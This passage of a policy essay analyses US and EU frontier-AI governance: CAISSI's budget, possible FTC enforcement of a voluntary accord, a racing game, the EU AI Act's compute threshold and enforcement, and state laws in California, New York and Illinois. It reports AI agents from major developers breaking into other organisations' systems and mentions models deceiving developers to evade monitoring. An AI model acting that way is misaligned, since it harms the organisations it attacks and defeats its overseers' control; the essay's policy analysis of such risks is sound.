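A small centre in the Commerce Department is the obvious body to run public tests. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and help with weapons, under voluntary arrangements with developers.

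CAISSI receives $10 million a year, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about a seventh of Heim and Koessler's estimate for the chip time of a single training run at 10^26 operations. Britain's equivalent has about eight times CAISSI's budget according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), or almost six times according to Transformer. Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed $20 million a year in a bill but thinks CAISSI needs closer to $100 million.

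CAISSI has also lost two directors in a year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as SC Media reported in *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The head of the centre's parent institute was still acting director in November. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and the Associated Press reported on 8 November that it had not resumed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear political pressure on its findings.

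CAISSI has no power to stop a release, and even much more funding would not change that. Transformer describes CAISSI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but no developer or federal agency has a legal duty to act on what they find. The NSA makes the designations under the June order, and the accord gives outside assessment to auditors whom the companies hire.

### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

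The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might enforce the accord. The companies made their promises in public, so the FTC might punish those that break them under consumer protection law. This is plausible for some of the promises.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC would have to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

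If a company announced in January that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the false claim would be fairly easy to prove. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since the accord does not define the word and no agency is responsible for defining it. A company that only "aimed" to hold a committee meeting has arguably kept its word even if the committee never meets. The dates from December therefore matter more than the accord's grander language, because an outsider can check whether a company met them.

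A company could also argue that it sincerely meant its promise in September and changed its plans later. That defence is weaker if the company kept advertising the promise. The FTC has also won settlements over broken privacy promises. It might have more trouble showing that the promise was material. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, but a developer could reply that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on the developer's board committees.

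Even if the FTC won, the case might not cost the company much. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can fine the company if it violates that order. The fine can therefore come years after the deception, which is a long time in AI development. Facebook agreed to a privacy order that became final in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

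Deception law requires companies to be honest but lets them decide how safe to be. A developer can avoid liability for future conduct by openly withdrawing a promise, much as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when no promise was made, but it must then show an actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test might cover a model that breaks into people's accounts, but it is poorly suited to a small chance of catastrophe.

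The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but it has not said whether it has found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. One would expect that request in a deception case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, so he helps run an administration policy that relies on companies' goodwill.

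The accord could have a slower effect through private lawsuits. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expects such commitments to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court would apply that standard only after a harmed party had sued.

### Why one company finds it hard to slow down alone

The accord does not limit how fast the companies build stronger models, although Amodei had asked for such restraint two weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed that developers admit embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, and warned that AI might soon coordinate large numbers of agents across the internet. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam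 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies also addressed pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Admitting an evaluator costs a company little of its lead, but slowing down could cost it all of it. A simple game shows the difficulty. Two developers each choose to be careful or to race, and earn the following:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
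| **Developer is careful** | 3 each | Developer 1, rival 4 |
| **Developer races** | Developer 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also races. Each developer therefore does better by racing whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by being careful.

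A penalty above 1 for racing reverses the result. With a penalty of 1.5, racing earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a racing one, less than being careful earns in either case. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect on a developer that weighs expected payoffs. The accord imposes no penalty, and a developer might count an FTC order years later as less than 1.

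The model assumes that the developers choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year, that each stays careful until the other races, and that both then race for good. A developer that breaks ranks gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year's earnings at a fraction d of the previous year's, the later losses are worth

d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

This exceeds 1 when d is above one half, so a reasonably patient developer would stay careful without any penalty. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and a one-year lead is not enough to win permanently. Many people in the industry doubt the second condition.

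Others dispute the payoffs. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), argues that racing may be a bad choice even for a selfish developer if it could end in a catastrophe that kills the winner too. If that danger cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, being careful becomes the best reply to a careful rival, and each developer mainly needs assurance that the other will be careful. Amodei's "Race to the Top" also changes the payoffs, since a careful company may earn more than 3 if it attracts better staff.

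Ferguson is suspicious of the whole idea and has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The game cannot rule this out because it omits customers and smaller firms, who might lose from a slower pace that suits both players.

Competition law also supports his suspicion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. They could see a joint decision to delay models or cap training as that kind of agreement, and good intentions may not help. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

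Each company is still free to slow down on its own, and agreements on how to test models are much safer under antitrust law than agreements on when to release them. The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over a particular plan, though its answer would not stop private plaintiffs from claiming triple damages. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also write an exemption or set a common pace. Competitors can legally lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning since 1961.

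## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold in law

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 that applies directly in all 27 member states, imposes extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of what the developer has promised. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and demand that they take a model off the European market.

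The Act sets only the compute threshold at which the duties begin. Each developer still defines how much risk is too much, in a document that the AI Office can examine and reject.

### From 10^25 operations to "systemic risk"

The Act's term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

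A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before the model exists, so the law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The reason, according to *Recital 112* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, is that training takes so much planning that developers allocate the computing power in advance. For example, a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, by the usual formula. If training runs at a steady pace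 for 100 days, the model will cross the 10^25 threshold on about day 42, but the developer knows this as soon as it approves the plan. The two weeks start then, possibly before training begins.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can also argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, they end when it informs the developer. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, which gives it a reason to test its model well.

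This defence gets easier to make every year, because the definition is relative to the best models of the time while the compute threshold is fixed. In early 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have been at or near the frontier. In late 2026, the developer of such a model can reasonably argue that it is far from the frontier.

The threshold can also miss a strong model that needed little compute. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute first, followed by others that include benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the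 EU. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which seems right after a summer in which agents broke into other companies' systems. A developer that objects to a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

Of these two procedures, the one for correcting false alarms works better, because a developer has good reason to contest a false alarm but little reason to report that a model trained with little compute is unusually strong. On a literal reading of Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much compute it used. But the FAQ describes only two routes into the class, crossing the compute threshold and being designated by the Commission, so a developer below the threshold could plausibly wait for the Commission to find its model.

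Another gap concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. According to the industry estimates from 2025, post-training takes well under a third of the total, so a company could redo all of an open-weight model's post-training, with different aims, without taking on these duties. The rule spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts a company that removes a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little compute.

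### The Code of Practice and the companies' own lines

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, sets out duties to evaluate a model, reduce its risks, report incidents and prevent theft. The evaluation must use state-of-the-art methods and include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Article 55 attaches no number to any of these duties, and it does not define the maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe or which capabilities a model must not have.

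The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts completed in July 2025, fills in some of this detail. The Code is voluntary. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs describe it as one way to comply with the duties for the most advanced models.

A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, much like those that companies already publish. For each systemic risk, it defines levels of capability, called tiers, and explains which it would consider unacceptable and why. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. When the developer compares its test results with the tiers, it must leave a safety margin, since the tests may have missed something and the model may improve later. It may go ahead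 only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable.

The Code leaves signatories to define the tiers themselves. The testing organisation METR drafted a template for developers in which one unacceptable tier is a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, but noted that the Code does not prescribe this wording. Two signatories can therefore set very different limits for the same danger, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for automated AI research.

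CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code still constrains developers. They choose how much risk to accept, but they must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is only partly true, because a signatory can still revise its framework between models, though it has to record the change, give its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office.

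The AI Office also receives a report on each model, and signatories must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. More importantly, the duty to mitigate systemic risks comes from the Act itself. If a company's tiers are so lax that they leave serious risks in place, the Commission can find that it has broken Article 55, even if it followed its own framework. No American company faced anything similar under the White House accord. But the Commission has no standard of its own for "acceptable" risk, so it would have to argue each case from the evidence, against a developer that knows its model much better.

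The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. When the Code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act. Under Article 53, a developer that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the same option exists for the duties in Article 55.

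### What a breach can cost

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing quickly. If turnover has since tripled, the maximum is 1% of the current figure.

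Before it fines a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings, hear the developer's side, and take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover both for a developer that sends misleading answers to a questionnaire and for one that refuses to recall a dangerous model. The actual fines would differ, since the Commission has to consider how serious the breach is and how long it lasts. Because the EU ultimately relies on a fine to stop a model, a developer that expects to gain more than 3% of its turnover by keeping a model on sale might decide to pay, though that would be reckless for a company with many European customers.

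### Does compute still find the right models?

In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the models in the top class to "a handful of companies". By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

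Most of the models above the threshold will soon be far from the frontier, and the time the AI Office spends on their notifications will leave it less time for the strongest models. The growing number of models above the threshold is not a defect in itself. If 300 models could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator should want to know about all 300.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / g^t, which equals 10^25 when

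t = log 10 / log g

This takes about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 1.3 years if g is 6. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, which is close to g = 3.

EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. At these two rates, a later training run of exactly 10^25 operations would match the following runs by the methods of that time:

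| Date of the 10^25 run | Equivalent in December 2023, threefold a year | Equivalent in December 2023, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| December 2025 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

On the slower assumption, a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute in December 2026 could match one trained with 27 times the threshold in December 2023. These are average rates for general performance. Progress in one dangerous skill, such as planning work with a pathogen, could be much faster or slower.

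How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the EU wants to watch whichever models lead the field, falling costs are no reason to lower it. The Commission's 2024 document roughly reflects this view when it mentions "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" as something that could change which models belong in the class. Adaptation is plausible for hacking, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but much less plausible for biological weapons. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would be about as dangerous three years later, and many more people could afford to train it.

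Developers have also improved models in ways that a compute total captures poorly or not at all. Six months before the duties began to apply, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total, but reinforcement learning has made the total a weaker guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Both models were probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a threshold of 10^26 might have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

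The threshold does not count computation at the time of use. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Producing one token with that model takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10^11. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 operations, and an answer with a million tokens of reasoning takes 10^17. The longer answer may solve a problem that the short one could not, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

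Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, is harder to classify. The small model's developer has to count the computation that produced those outputs, since the Act's recitals include synthetic data, but probably not the large model's original training, where most of the capability came from.

The best-known critique is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as many. The example shows how quickly a model trained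 with less compute can overtake one trained with more, but it does not show the EU's threshold failing, because both models fall below it.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. They argue that it is hard to game because a developer that cuts compute to escape the rules usually ends up with a weaker model. Distillation and reinforcement learning have weakened that argument a good deal. But a developer still knows the compute figure before training starts, and a regulator can still check it against chips and cloud bills.

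The threshold still catches the strongest models, which are trained with far more than 10^25 operations, even though Hooker is right that compute is a poor measure of danger. It is more likely to miss models trained with less compute that are a generation or two behind, including open-weight ones. For those, the EU relies on designation, which requires the AI Office to notice them.

### Raising or replacing the number

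The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends a limited part of a law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This process is much quicker than passing a new law, but it gives a small number of officials control over which companies the rules cover, subject to a veto by elected politicians.

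The Commission had not used this power by July 2026. That month the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), mainly to simplify and delay other rules, and left the threshold at 10^25.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be the simplest change, and it would spare developers whose models are no longer close to the frontier. But those developers can already use the rebuttal, and the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that a higher threshold might also miss some models that are close to the frontier.

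Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, a steady load for a regulator. But a developer would have to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they keep secret. A single enormous run could also exempt several other models without making them any safer. The Commission could solve the first problem by publishing a figure every year. The second problem is a reason to let the threshold rise only slowly.

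Hooker also prefers a moving threshold, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop compute and regulate the largest developers as companies. The Act already allows something like Hooker's index, because the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to Article 51. These would help with finished models but can't replace compute before training, so the sensible course is probably to keep 10^25 as a simple early warning and focus on designating strong models below it.

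### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use these powers when talks are not enough. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

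The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. The questions went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Such requests come before any formal investigation and do not imply that a company has broken the law (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

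The Commission then took a sharper tone because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier urged developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

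Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents. But she said the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in any duty to report. Under the Code, a signatory must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, so the deadline does not apply to breaches it never notices.

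The AI Office can look for problems itself, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office also relies on the Scientific Panel and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on models that a company uses only internally.

There is no sign so far of a fine, a recall or a formal finding against any developer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Later that month, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

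Lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches, Constantin reports. One likely dispute concerns its duties, which fall on companies that put a model on the European market. The FAQ extends them to internal use only if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. If the model behind such an attack has never been on sale, its developer can argue that most of the duties did not yet apply. The Commission can reply that developers must notify it of models still in training, and that a break-in at a company with European users affects people's rights. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and only after a developer challenges a Commission decision.

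## California, New York and Illinois: laws that enforce the company's own thresholds

Congress has passed no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois each have a law covering frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers of these models must set and publish their own capability thresholds, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules.

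### Two predecessors

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A company training a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies that reported could go on training and releasing models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

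California's legislature tried a stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court.

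Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

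The point about smaller models is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but it is a reason to cover more models. Exactly a year later, Newsom instead signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. His other objection is more consistent with both the veto and the later signing, since SB 53 requires much less of developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to opposition from the technology industry.

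Between the two bills, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 enacts that approach in a form that an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as "very light-touch".

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one and intends to use that much. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the text does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts. The developer must use that much compute itself, so a company that removes the safeguards from someone else's open-weight model appears to fall outside the law.

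Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, the risks of internal use, and how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself sets no capability threshold and no standard for how good a safeguard must be.

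When a large developer makes a new model available to outsiders, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. For models that only its own staff use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over the model. They also cover cases where a model deceives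 its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

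A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or honesty, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it several hundred times that amount. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, so one that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no fine under that clause.

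### Broken promises and badly drawn thresholds

Suppose a strict developer and a lax developer each release, without safeguards, a model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The strict developer's framework forbids releasing such a model without strong safeguards. The lax developer's forbids release only if a model could plan and carry out an entire attack by itself. California can fine the strict developer for breaking its framework, but not the lax developer, which followed its own.

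The state has some power over a lax developer. A framework with no thresholds would probably not comply, and a developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But an honest and complete framework is legal even if it is inadequate. A developer can even loosen a threshold shortly before a release, as long as it publishes the revised framework with a justification within 30 days.

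This gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer protecting a developer from fines will advise it to keep its framework vague and put its more ambitious promises somewhere else. OpenAI may have innocent reasons for keeping its legal document separate from its Preparedness Framework, but the separation means that a state may not be able to enforce a company's best-known thresholds.

SB 53 also gives nobody the power to halt a release, although the Attorney General might seek an injunction under California's general law on unfair competition. But unlike the White House accord, SB 53 allows someone outside the company to take it to court if it publishes a threshold in its legal framework and then ignores it.

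### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what these frameworks have to cover. SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

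A cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage may fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, because the model had human oversight. A thousand separate frauds that cost $10 million each may also fall outside it, although they add up to $10 billion. Losses in share value don't count, nor does information that anyone could find in a similar form without a model. The definition also exempts lawful activities of the federal government, which would include many military uses.

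The harm thresholds have changed from bill to bill. SB 1047 used mass casualties or $500 million in damage. New York's legislature first chose 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, then adopted the definition in California's law almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois's act "generally tracks" the California and New York laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

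None of these definitions gives a probability, so each developer has to decide for itself how likely 60 deaths must be before the risk is "material". One developer might ignore any risk below 1% a year while another ignores only those below one in 100,000, a thousandfold difference, and both could probably defend their reading in court. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation put numbers on such risks, but a legislature that did so for AI would need a way to estimate the risks.

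### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS. An earlier draft also required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

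Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced the whole text with one based on California's, removing the stop line and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%.

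The amended act, in force from 1 January 2027, is still stricter than SB 53 in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives the state no grounds to refuse a properly completed statement because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. Large developers also pay for the new office that supervises them. The office can write rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, but it has no clear power to set capability thresholds.

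In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's act, but large developers do not have to publish frameworks or undergo audits until 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
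| **Compute threshold** | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| **Who sets capability thresholds** | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Whistleblower rules in the act** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties for Illinois come from a summary by a software vendor, Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

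The act's main advance is requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the act and whether their internal controls work. The act also has rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor should therefore discover that the strict developer broke its framework. But complying with the act mostly means following a developer's own framework, so the lax developer could pass the audit.

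The auditor also depends on the developer for its fee. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls this a potential conflict of interest. California's law on private verifiers, SB 813, does not require developers to hire one.

Across the country, the strictest bills have failed and those that mirror what the industry already does have passed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In California and New York, the governors opposed forbidding releases even though the legislatures were willing to do it. That weakens the idea that legislators are too timid to set such limits, but a governor who has to worry about companies leaving the state may always be more cautious. A federal law that displaced state rules could make all three acts irrelevant.

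### Should the size of the company matter?

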